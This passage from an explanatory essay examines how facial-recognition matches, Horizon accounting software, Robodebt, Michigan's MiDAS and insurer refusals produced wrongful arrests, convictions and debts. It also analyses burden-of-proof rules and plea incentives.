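Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was jailed for even longer. In July 2025, police arrested her over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports her lawsuit's claim that software had linked the photo on a fraudster's fake identity card to her picture on social media. She could not pay the $100,000 bail and stayed in jail until Christmas Eve, when prosecutors dropped the charges because bank records placed her in Tennessee.

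The match was not the only reason for her detention. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that she spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail, and by her own account authorities there were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. Fargo's police chief later admitted "investigative errors", but the city denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

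Even the police can fail to know which software they have relied on. MPR News (2026) reported that Fargo's police chief learned only in March 2026, months after Lipps's release, that the lead had come from AI software at a nearby department and not from a state database. Her lawyer could hardly have obtained an accurate account of the search from the Fargo police before then.

| Person | Time in jail | Evidence of innocence |
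|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | 10 days | Receipt for a money transfer 30 miles away |
| Robert Dillon | 1 night | Home over 300 miles away, and no trace of his vehicles near the crime |
| Jalil Richardson | Nearly 3 months | Timesheets from a job 400 miles away |
| Angela Lipps | More than 5 months | Bank records from Tennessee |

Jacksonville police suspected a third man because of a face match, in an operation against people who solicit children online. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, calls him "Nick" and reports that the case cost him $45,000. A court also separated him from his daughter. Prosecutors keep a list of officers whose credibility is in doubt, which can warn defence lawyers in later cases. Webster-Bass (2026) reports in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* that prosecutors left the officer in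 Nick's case off the list because it is generally for dishonesty, not mistakes. A defendant in one of her future cases would therefore not learn from the list that she had relied too heavily on a face match.

None of the four people in the table had to show what was wrong with the software. They all had evidence that they were somewhere else, or at least had no connection to the place. For Richardson and Lipps, the immediate problem was that officials took months to act on ordinary records, and access to the software's code might not have made them act sooner.

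These people are also not typical of everyone who faces a false match. The ACLU of Florida complaint counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026. Cases usually become known because someone discovers the error, which is easier when the suspect was in another state. Someone who lives near the crime scene and spent the evening alone may have no evidence of innocence to show a prosecutor. If that person pleads guilty, the conviction stands and there may be no reason to re-examine the match. The known cases prove that false matches put innocent people in jail, but because of this selection effect, they can't be used to work out how many others pleaded guilty.

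### Why a test helps the innocent more

Innocent people may lose more from opacity than guilty people do, because a fair test of a match should usually help the innocent and hurt the guilty. This is not obvious, since opacity makes it harder for both to contest the match.

Suppose an innocent person and a guilty person are each charged on the strength of the same face match. As in the earlier example, the plea offer is 12 months, the sentence after a trial is 60 months, the chance of conviction is 25%, and waiting for trial counts as 2 months. Each of them can expect 0.25 × 60 + 2 = 17 months from going to trial, which is more than the 12 months offered, so both plead guilty.

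Now suppose the person can have the match tested, which means a loss of 2 months, and the prosecutor keeps the offer open during the test. The test discredits the match 60% of the time if the person is innocent and 10% of the time if the person is guilty. A discredited match lowers the chance of conviction to 5%, so going to trial then means an expected loss of 3 + 2 = 5 months. If the test does not discredit the match, the person takes the offer.

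An innocent person who orders the test loses 2 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 12 = 9.8 months on average, which is better than pleading guilty straight away. A guilty person who orders it loses 2 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 13.3 months on average, which is worse than pleading guilty. The innocent person therefore asks for the test and the guilty one takes the offer. Without a test, both behave the same way, so the prosecutor cannot tell them apart.

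This depends on how often the test exposes a false match. At these costs, an innocent person gains only if it does so more than about 29% of the time. A second program might not reach that rate, because it may also wrongly match an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit. A defendant who already has an alibi gains less from the test. Parks, for example, did not need it to show where he had been. Opacity therefore harms people most when they have no alibi and a good test would have exposed the false match.

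Secrecy can also help defendants if prosecutors expect courts to penalise it. A prosecutor who has to choose between explaining the software and losing the identification may drop the case. Arteaga told the New Jersey Monitor that another prisoner hugged him in a courthouse holding cell and said Arteaga's case was the reason he was going home. This is only one story, but it suggests that a right to disclosure can increase bargaining power even for people who never see the software. But Tamar Lerer, a New Jersey public defender, said prosecutors often still claim to have no information about the software and tell defence lawyers to subpoena it themselves.

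### Only a lead

Police and prosecutors often answer that the software's reliability matters little because a match is only a lead. The Maryland court in *Geiger* agreed, writing that "[r]eliability does not matter" because the face search was not evidence at the trial, where the judge had compared two licence photos directly. After Richardson's release, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told Action News Jax that face recognition was "just one tool in a large toolbox" and pointed to the two witnesses who had identified him.

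This is a good answer when the later evidence doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance. If a face search leads police to a man who has the stolen money and whose fingerprints are on the till, it hardly matters how they found him. Rouse points out that police have sometimes consulted psychics, and courts do not examine how psychics work unless a party offers their claims as evidence. But unlike a psychic, a face search selects suspects for their resemblance to the culprit, which can make a later identification less reliable.

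Face recognition picks out suspects because they resemble the culprit. Police usually fill the rest of a lineup with people who resemble the suspect, not the culprit. An innocent suspect is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, and an honest witness may well choose him. The witness then seems to confirm the match but may only be reacting to the same resemblance. According to the Dillon complaint, witnesses had picked the wrong person from a photo lineup in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests linked to face recognition.

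Contradictory evidence does not always stop an arrest either. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search and a lineup. She was eight months pregnant, but the victim had not described the carjacker as pregnant. She spent eleven hours in jail, and prosecutors took a month to drop the case. Additional evidence protects a suspect only if it is independent of the face match and police take it seriously. For this reason, Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face match and a photo lineup.

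### Witnesses and informants are opaque too

Another objection is that human evidence is also hard to examine. Nobody can inspect a witness's memory, and American courts often let police keep an informant's name secret. In *Defending Face-Recognition Technology*, the law professor Henry Perritt argues that existing criminal procedure can deal with face matches. Defence lawyers can ask a judge to exclude an unreliable identification, cross-examine the people who made it and call their own experts. On this view, special rules for face recognition are unnecessary and could push police back towards witnesses who make more mistakes.

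The comparison is fair in one important respect, since human evidence can also go untested. A defendant who pleads guilty in the first week has tested neither the eyewitness nor the software, and a secret informant may be at least as hard to challenge as a secret program. Rouse cites a study in which about 37% of witnesses picked someone known to be innocent. If opacity leads innocent people to plead guilty, there is no reason to think this happens only with software.

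But the existing procedures work less well when a search is hidden. A lawyer can ask a witness about the lighting, the distance and how long they saw the robber, but not about a face search that nobody has mentioned, and the witness may not know that software chose the photo. For eyewitness evidence, an expert can draw on decades of research to tell a jury how often witnesses are wrong and what makes them less reliable. No comparable research exists on police face searches as a whole, so an expert can explain what might have gone wrong in a search but not how likely it was.

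Perritt's defence is most convincing for a defendant who knows about the search, has the image and the list of candidates, and can wait for a hearing. Lynch learned about the search and went to trial, but he never received the other photos. Arteaga won a ruling that he was entitled to the details, but pleaded guilty without receiving them.

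## Burden of proof: who must show that the software was right

When neither side can find out whether a program made a mistake, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. Criminal courts in England and Wales assume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it did not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up this presumption of reliability as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

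The presumption covers only one fact within the accusation, that the machine worked. It is separate from the burden of proof, which requires the prosecution to prove the whole accusation, and from admissibility, which determines whether a court may consider a piece of evidence.

Suppose a camera records a driver at 50 miles per hour in a 40 zone. The prosecution still has to make the court sure that the driver was speeding, but it does not have to call a witness to show that the camera worked, because the court presumes that it did. If the driver has dashcam footage of the sign changing just before the flash, the prosecution must then prove that the camera was applying the right limit. A driver without footage has no evidence against the reading and will probably lose. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, therefore argued that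 the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases.

As with fraud flags, a computer can have a good overall record and still be wrong in many of the cases where it reports a problem. This weakens the presumption, which seems reasonable because computers usually work. Imagine a company with 10,000 branches. Each month, its software reports a false shortfall in one branch in 1,000, and staff steal from one branch in 2,000. The software therefore reports ten false shortfalls and five real ones. It is right about 99.9% of the branches, but two thirds of the shortfalls it reports are false.

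### Section 69 and its repeal

Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the side using a computer document as evidence to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. That side also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Otherwise the document was inadmissible.

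In 1997 the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament did so in 1999, and the presumption has applied since 2000. The accuser now has to prove that the software was working only if the accused first shows that it may not have been. The repeal therefore moved much of the cost of testing the software from the accuser to the accused.

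Both section 69 and the presumption depend on whether the computer was working properly. That test suits an accounting program, since recording a sale that never happened is plainly a malfunction. It suits face recognition less well, because a program that picks out an innocent lookalike may be working as its makers intended. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both rules were outdated now that police and courts use systems whose outputs are probabilities.

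### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

Britain's best-known failure of computer evidence involved Horizon, ordinary accounting software with no AI. The technology company Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office installed it in its branches in 2000, the year the presumption took effect. Sub-postmasters, who run these branches, had to use it.

Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If it recorded a £500 sale that never took place, the calculated cash total was £500 more than the amount in the till, and the difference looked like a loss or a theft. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes one branch where Royal Mail's own engineers saw such "phantom" transactions, but Fujitsu still blamed the users. At another branch, a sub-postmaster whom the Post Office had trusted to train others moved £2,000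 between two terminals, and the money disappeared from Horizon's records.

Mr Justice Fraser, a High Court judge, examined the software in a case brought by about 580 sub-postmasters. In 2019 he found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had caused lasting effects. He called the version used until 2010 "not remotely robust".

At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster had to declare the accounts complete before the branch could start a new one. Horizon had no function for disputing a figure. A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall could pay it, ask the Post Office to deduct it from their future income, or falsely declare that the cash was there. They could also call a helpline to challenge the shortfall, but the Post Office still treated it as an undisputed debt. Resigning did not cancel the debt. The sub-postmasters in Fraser's case claimed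 losses of about £18 million, or roughly £31,000 each.

### Why sub-postmasters could not disprove them

Fujitsu kept a complete record of every keystroke in every branch, which could have shown what had happened. The Post Office had a contractual right to these audit data, but the contract limited how many requests it could make each year. It relied on other records instead because getting the audit data took time and money. When Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster facing prosecution, asked for Horizon data in 2009, officials objected to the cost.

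Fujitsu also kept logs of known errors. As far as the Court of Appeal could tell, the Post Office had not disclosed them in any of the 42 prosecutions before it. Sub-postmasters also did not know that Fujitsu could change a branch's data remotely, in a way that made the change look like their own. They knew that the accusation came from software, but they could not test the software and did not know how often it failed.

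The Post Office knew more about its software's faults than it admitted. A note considered at a 2010 meeting of Post Office and Fujitsu staff described a bug that was affecting about 40 branches. It listed the risks if branches found out, including giving them "ammunition to blame Horizon" for future discrepancies. That year a senior manager, Rod Ismay, wrote a report defending the system. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that if it seemed to doubt its own software, it would have to stop all its prosecutions.

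Ismay also cited past prosecutions as evidence that the sub-postmasters were guilty and Horizon was not at fault. This reasoning was circular. Some sub-postmasters had pleaded guilty because they could not show what was wrong with Horizon, and their convictions then became a reason not to examine it.

### Pleading guilty to false accounting

The Post Office brought these prosecutions itself, so the organisation demanding the money also decided whom to charge and what plea to accept. It usually charged people with theft, fraud or false accounting (dishonestly falsifying records for gain or to cause someone a loss). A theft charge depended on Horizon correctly showing that money was missing. A false accounting charge could also rest on the sub-postmaster's own signature. Someone who had declared non-existent cash to keep the branch open had created evidence against themselves, even if a bug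 had caused the shortfall.

Prosecutors could therefore charge a defendant with theft, then offer to drop the charge in return for a guilty plea to false accounting. Josephine Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, was accused of stealing about £36,000, although the Post Office's investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting and repaid the money, and prosecutors dropped the theft charge. They had decided not to accept a plea that blamed Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, so her plea also kept the software's reliability from being examined in court.

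Hamilton avoided prison, and Helm's experiment suggests that the chance to do so can tempt even innocent people to plead guilty. The uncertainty about Horizon made plea offers harder to refuse. A sub-postmaster who could not explain the missing money had little to tell a jury, and at trial would risk a theft conviction to avoid a lesser one.

Courts convicted more than 900 people because of Horizon, according to Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*. There appears to be no official count of how many pleaded guilty.

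Those who pleaded guilty had little chance of a successful appeal, because English courts rarely find a conviction unsafe after a clear and deliberate guilty plea. They can do so if the plea was "founded upon" the prosecution's failure to disclose evidence, but the person first has to discover that such evidence exists. The 42 people in the Hamilton case were convicted between 2003 and 2013, and only two of them had appealed before. In 2021 the court quashed the convictions of 39, after the Post Office conceded that they had not had a fair trial. It upheld the other three because Horizon's reliability was not essential to those cases. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions through a special Act.

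These corrections depended on years of campaigning and on a group lawsuit that no defendant could have run alone. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish, one of the campaigners, telling the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence.

### Whether the presumption was to blame

The presumption may have had less to do with these convictions than its critics suggest. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the Post Office Scandal website, notes that nobody is known to have cited the presumption in any case involving a sub-postmaster. The Court of Appeal based its decision on failures of investigation and disclosure. Prosecutors already had a duty to hand over material that could help the defence. If the Post Office had disclosed the error logs, defendants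 would have had the evidence needed to rebut the presumption.

Section 69 might not have protected the Horizon defendants even if it had still been in force. In statements for several prosecutions, Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, said he fully believed Horizon "will accurately record all data". In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had known about at least two bugs and left them out. A court that knew nothing of the bugs might have accepted such a statement as proof that Horizon worked.

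Wrongful convictions also occurred while section 69 applied. In a speech, Beamish described a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998 and who learned only in February 2026 that her conviction had been overturned (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026). The case shows that having the rule in force was not enough to prevent her wrongful conviction. It does not show that the rule was useless, because Beamish did not say whether she pleaded guilty or whether anyone raised section 69 at her trial.

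A presumption can affect a case even if nobody cites it. A defence lawyer who expects the court to accept the computer's figures has to find a fault before advising the client to fight. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the British professional body for computing, told the ministry that finding a fault was "exceptionally difficult", partly because defendants struggled to get system logs and error reports. The Court of Appeal noted that the Post Office had prosecuted on the basis that Horizon's data were accurate, and that defendants received legal advice and decided how to plead in that context.

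Better disclosure would have told defendants about Horizon's known errors, but only if the Post Office had kept proper records. In 2013, Clarke learned that someone had given an instruction to destroy the minutes of a call about Horizon's problems. If the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon worked, missing records would have been a problem for the prosecution as well. Neither change would have affected what happened before a case reached court, when the Post Office presumed that sub-postmasters were responsible for any shortfall and expected them to repay it unless they could prove otherwise.

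### Attempts at reform

Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on the presumption. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of programs that detect fraud or plagiarism. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

This boundary would spare prosecutors from proving that a phone works every time they rely on a text message. It is less clear for devices that both record and analyse. The English motorway cameras photographed cars accurately, but some compared the cars' speed with a limit that no longer applied, so the resulting accusations were wrong. A face search raises the same difficulty, since the image is a recording but the match comes from software.

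Ministers have mostly objected to the burden and delay that reform could cause. In April 2024 Viscount Camrose, then a Conservative minister, said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so reform could impede prosecutors. That December Baroness Jones, a minister in the new Labour government, warned of "unnecessary delays". Baroness Kidron, who has campaigned for reform, answered that if computer evidence is so common, it is all the more important that courts can question it.

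The cost of proving that the software was right depends on whether the accuser must do so in every case or only when someone challenges the result. Suppose a police force brings 100,000 camera cases a year, and showing that the camera worked costs £50 each time. Proof in every case would cost £5 million. If 2% of drivers challenged the reading, proof in only those cases would cost £100,000. But the saving comes from not checking the other 98%, and some of those drivers may have paid only because they had no way to tell whether the camera was wrong.

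In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, said the government was listening but had not yet found an answer, which she called "a question of bandwidth". Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal and returned in March with a more flexible one, Parallel Parliament reports. Her Amendment 21 would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

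In that debate, Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, compared the rules in other countries, drawing on a letter from Levitt. According to Levitt, French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice in these countries had not stopped working. This is a fair reply to the most alarming predictions, but it does not show how thoroughly those courts check the evidence, or how often people plead guilty before anyone checks it.

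Chakrabarti withdrew Amendment 21 too, after Levitt indicated that she would rather change the procedure rules than the law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show the committee discussing the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate.

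These drafts are much narrower than Amendment 21. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admissibility. Those conditions cover matters such as whether a person entered accurate information into a computer, but Horizon could produce a false shortfall even from accurate entries. The next set of rules the committee signed, in June, did not include the drafts. In mid-2026, more than a year after the call for evidence closed, the presumption still applied.

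### A draft American rule

In the United States, a committee of judges and lawyers has drafted a rule that deals with reliability more directly. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) put the draft, Rule 707, out for public comment until February 2026. If someone offered a machine's output in federal court without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the standard for experts whenever a person giving the same opinion would have to meet it. Whoever offered the output would have to show that it was based on sufficient data and a reliable method, and that the method had been applied reliably to the facts of the case. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments.

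Under this rule, prosecutors offering a face match would have to show that the program was reliable for this kind of use, such as searching with a blurry still, and not only that it had run without a fault. The rule therefore covers errors that section 69 could miss, where a program works as designed but is too inaccurate to support the accusation.

| Rule | When someone has to prove that the evidence is sound | What they have to prove |
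|---|---|---|
| Section 69 (until 2000) | Whenever they rely on a computer document | The computer worked properly, or its faults did not matter |
| Presumption of reliability (since 2000) | Once the other side shows that there may have been a fault | The computer worked properly |
| Amendment 21 (withdrawn) | Once the other side makes a reasonable challenge | The evidence is reliable |
| Rule 707 (draft) | Whenever they offer expert-like output without an expert | The method is reliable and suits the case |

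Critics feared that Rule 707 would make it easier to use AI evidence without a human expert, leaving the defence with nobody to cross-examine. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, as replying that "the status quo already allows this". She suggested that the rule refer to "computer-generated conclusions", a more precise term for the relevant evidence than "machine-generated evidence".

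In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2026), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action on the draft rule for now. It had revised the draft and planned to study it further, along with deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images made with AI.

Even if the rule is adopted, it will apply only to evidence offered in court. A similar rule would have made no difference in *Lynch* or *Geiger*, where the prosecution did not offer the face search as evidence. Police could still treat a match as a lead, make an arrest and obtain a guilty plea without anyone having to show that the software was reliable.

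### People who plead before a trial

As defenders of plea bargaining argue, a trial rule can help people who never go to trial if it changes what both sides expect a court to do. But both sides must be able to predict the ruling, and waiting for it must not be too hard on the defendant.

Suppose prosecutors charge an innocent sub-postmaster with theft, which would mean 24 months in prison if she were convicted at trial. They offer to accept a guilty plea to false accounting instead, which would mean 6 months. Waiting for trial is as bad for her as 1 month in prison. The table uses the same formula as before for the expected loss from contesting, p × L + W + T.

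| Who has to prove what | p | p × L | W | T | Cost of contesting | Response to an offer of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has to find the fault | 0.40 | 9.6 | 1 | 3 | 13.6 | Accept |
| Prosecutors have to test the software properly | 0.15 | 3.6 | 1 | 1 | 5.6 | Refuse |
| Prosecutors only need a statement that it worked | 0.35 | 8.4 | 1 | 1 | 10.4 | Accept |

The last two rows differ in what the court accepts as proof. If a short statement from the supplier is enough, the new rule saves the defendant some money but hardly improves her chances, so she still pleads guilty. Jenkins's statements show how easily this could happen.

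A demanding test may not be enough either. In the second row, contesting is only slightly better for the defendant than accepting the offer. If the test delayed the trial and made the wait as bad as 3 months in prison, contesting would be as bad as 7.6 months in prison, and she would plead guilty. Prosecutors could get the same result by improving their offer from 6 months to 5. They would have a reason to do so if they doubted that the software would pass, because a plea would avoid the test.

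A rule that applies only when someone objects is also weak because people who plead guilty do not challenge the evidence. Amendment 21 would have let in any computer evidence that nobody challenged. A defendant with a good lawyer might use the threat of an objection to get a better offer or have the charge dropped, but one who did not know that the software could be wrong would gain nothing. Kidron asked ministers how a person harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced it.

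Nearly all US federal convictions rest on guilty pleas, so Rule 707 would affect most criminal cases only through what lawyers expected a judge to decide. No experiment appears to have tested whether people become less willing to plead guilty when the accuser has to prove that the software worked. The research on advice suggests that the answer would depend heavily on lawyers, since an adviser's recommendation strongly affected whether innocent students conceded. If the prosecution has to produce test results, a lawyer can wait to see them before advising a client to plead guilty, provided the court's timetable and the prosecution's offer allow it.

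Rules of criminal evidence also do not help people who are never charged. Some sub-postmasters borrowed money or used their savings to repay shortfalls they did not believe were real, and a benefit agency can likewise leave a claimant to disprove a debt without taking the claimant to court. Arbuthnot asked Levitt to consider the rules for civil cases as well. Even those rules would help only if the person disputed the debt and the case reached a judge.

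## Silence: automated decisions that stand because nobody appeals

Someone who misses an appeal deadline concedes by default, whether or not they meant to accept the decision. Unlike most defendants who plead guilty, they normally have no offer to weigh and no lawyer or judge to tell them what they are giving up.

The research on guilty pleas applies only partly to automated decisions that nobody appeals. The perceived chance of losing and the burdens of waiting and of testing the evidence still matter, but the findings on jail and long sentences are less relevant to a debt or a refused treatment.

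Innocence may also protect people less here than in plea bargaining. In Helm's account, innocent people resist plea offers because accepting would require a false admission. Missing an appeal deadline requires no admission, so an honest claimant can ignore the letter, or pay a debt she thinks is wrong, without saying that she cheated. This is an inference, because plea experiments ask participants for an answer and don't test what happens when people fail to respond.

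### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and left them to correct the result. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Her average income was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits, even though she had reported everything correctly.

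To disprove the debt, she had to show what she had earned each fortnight, for example with payslips. The scheme covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. Some people therefore needed records from employers they had left years before. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), law professor Terry Carney says the department's data showed steady fortnightly earnings for only 7% of recipients.

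Carney counts 794,000 false and unlawful debts against about 526,000 people. *Accountability and justice* gives an older estimate, that the government pursued about 381,000 people for almost A$752 million, or roughly A$2,000 each. Yet the tribunal that heard appeals dealt with only about five in every 10,000 debts. More people than that must have objected, since they could first ask the department to reconsider. Others could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes.

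Those who reached the tribunal often won. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister said a public inquiry had found 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging. Each ruling helped one person but left the method in place for everyone else. The department did not appeal these losses, and first-level hearings were private, so the public did not learn of the rulings. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" of the tribunal. Carney sat on the tribunal and the department ignored his rulings, so he is not a neutral observer, but the inquiry's findings support his account.

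The government also avoided a ruling in open court for a time. A recipient brought a test case in February 2019, and the government cancelled her debt that May, just before the hearing, so the court had nothing to decide. It also cancelled the debt in a second case, but that case went ahead because the government refused to pay interest on money it had already collected. The hypothetical agency described earlier would behave the same way, dropping the few demands that people contest and collecting on the rest.

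In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. The next year it settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It did not first work out what each person owed. Some had probably been overpaid, so the number of unlawful debts does not measure how often the software was wrong about an overpayment.

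### Michigan's fraud findings

People who stayed silent in Australia ended up with a debt, while Michigan's unemployment agency treated silence as proof of fraud. The agency's software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went into use in October 2013 and followed fixed rules, with no machine learning.

In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the software handled conflicts between an employer's records and a claimant's. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If the claimant did not answer, the software recorded that they had deliberately lied, although it had no way to establish intent. Answering could lead to the same result, because some of the multiple-choice options triggered a fraud finding even if the claimant also said the mistake was unintentional.

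A consulting company had recommended that the agency warn people what would happen if they did not reply, but the new form left out the warning. The same company advised spreading a claimant's earnings evenly when nobody supplied better figures, a shortcut that Robodebt later used.

The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. It told Patti Jo Cahoo to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380. Saying nothing multiplied what a person stood to lose, whereas a guilty plea usually reduces it. With roughly $35,000 at stake, even a one-in-ten chance of winning was worth about $3,500, far more than an appeal would cost most people. The cost of appealing therefore cannot explain why someone in Cahoo's position would do nothing.

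Many people did not know they had been accused. The agency posted Cahoo's questionnaire to an online account she had stopped reading because she no longer claimed benefits. It sent Kristen Mendyk's to an old address. The notices gave people 30 days to appeal but did not explain that they could appeal late with a good reason. After the 30 days, the software sent demands for payment, and the agency took tax refunds and wages from people who did not pay. Claimants were sometimes partly responsible for missing these messages. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, and Mendyk knew she had to keep her address up to date.

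Mendyk's case ended much like a plea bargain. The agency had charged her $32,748. She acknowledged misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake. In 2017, during her bankruptcy, she signed a judgment admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70.

The software flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of them and found 93% to be wrong. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, that rate applies to findings that no human had reviewed, so it may not hold for the rest. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, which would be around three quarters of the flagged cases. Someone wrongly accused of fraud may still have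 been overpaid, as Mendyk's case shows.

It is not clear how many people appealed in time, but those who did usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud finding, according to a state audit. The later review found almost the same error rate, which suggests that people who did not appeal had about as strong a case as those who did.

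Public criticism and lawsuits, more than individual appeals, ended the automated findings. The agency stopped making them in August 2015, and in a 2017 settlement it agreed to suspend collection and review past cases. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency was still taking a quarter of Jason Doss's pay after a judge had ordered it to suspend collection, and had by then taken more than $14,000. Michigan law now forbids fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. In January 2024, almost nine years after the main class action began, a court approved $20 million for about 3,000 people.

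The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check. It made tens of thousands of parents repay large sums, often over small paperwork mistakes, and even parents who appealed often lost. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so more appeals before then would have done little for these parents. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the approach in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

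### Refused health care

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before a treatment. The best figures cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that serve more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans. In 2024 these plans refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to the health policy organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019.

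The table compares these refusals with those in two other groups. Traditional Medicare is the part of Medicare the government runs itself. Marketplace plans are policies people buy through HealthCare.gov. Their figures come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) and cover bills that insurers refused to pay after treatment.

| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded at least partly |
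|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment (2024) | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, before treatment (2022) | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Marketplace plans, after treatment (2024) | 0.3% | 34% |

Some refusals by marketplace plans cost the patient nothing, which makes the low appeal rate less alarming. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, for a quarter of the refusals, and lack of medical need for only 5%.

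Success rates also depend on the appeal system. A Medicare Advantage plan that rejects an appeal has to send the case to an independent reviewer, whether or not the patient asks. A federal watchdog has suggested that this makes plans review their own denials more carefully. A successful appeal does not always mean the plan made a mistake, because the doctor may have left a document out of the original request.

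KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of appeals in Medicare Advantage succeeded in 2025. The new figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it does not show that refusals became more accurate. For treatment requests, 47% of appeals succeeded in privately run Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans.

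None of these rates measures automated refusals alone, because the federal figures do not separate refusals that software recommended from those a person made unaided. Insurers use artificial intelligence to review some requests, and KFF thinks technology helps explain why they typically answer within about a day.

### What reversal rates cannot prove

An 80% success rate on appeal covers only the refusals that patients appealed, so the error rate across all refusals could be lower or higher. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 requests, patients appeal 12 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses 80% of those. If the appeals were decided correctly, on average 9.6 of the 12 refusals were wrong and 2.4 were right. Nobody has checked the other 88, so the insurer's overall error rate could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all 88 were right, to 97.6%, if all 88 were wrong.

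In general, if a is the share of decisions that people appeal and r is the share of appeals that succeed, the share of wrong decisions lies between

a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, this gives a range of 9.3% to 97.8%. For marketplace plans, the range is 0.1% to 99.8%, which is so wide that it is almost useless.

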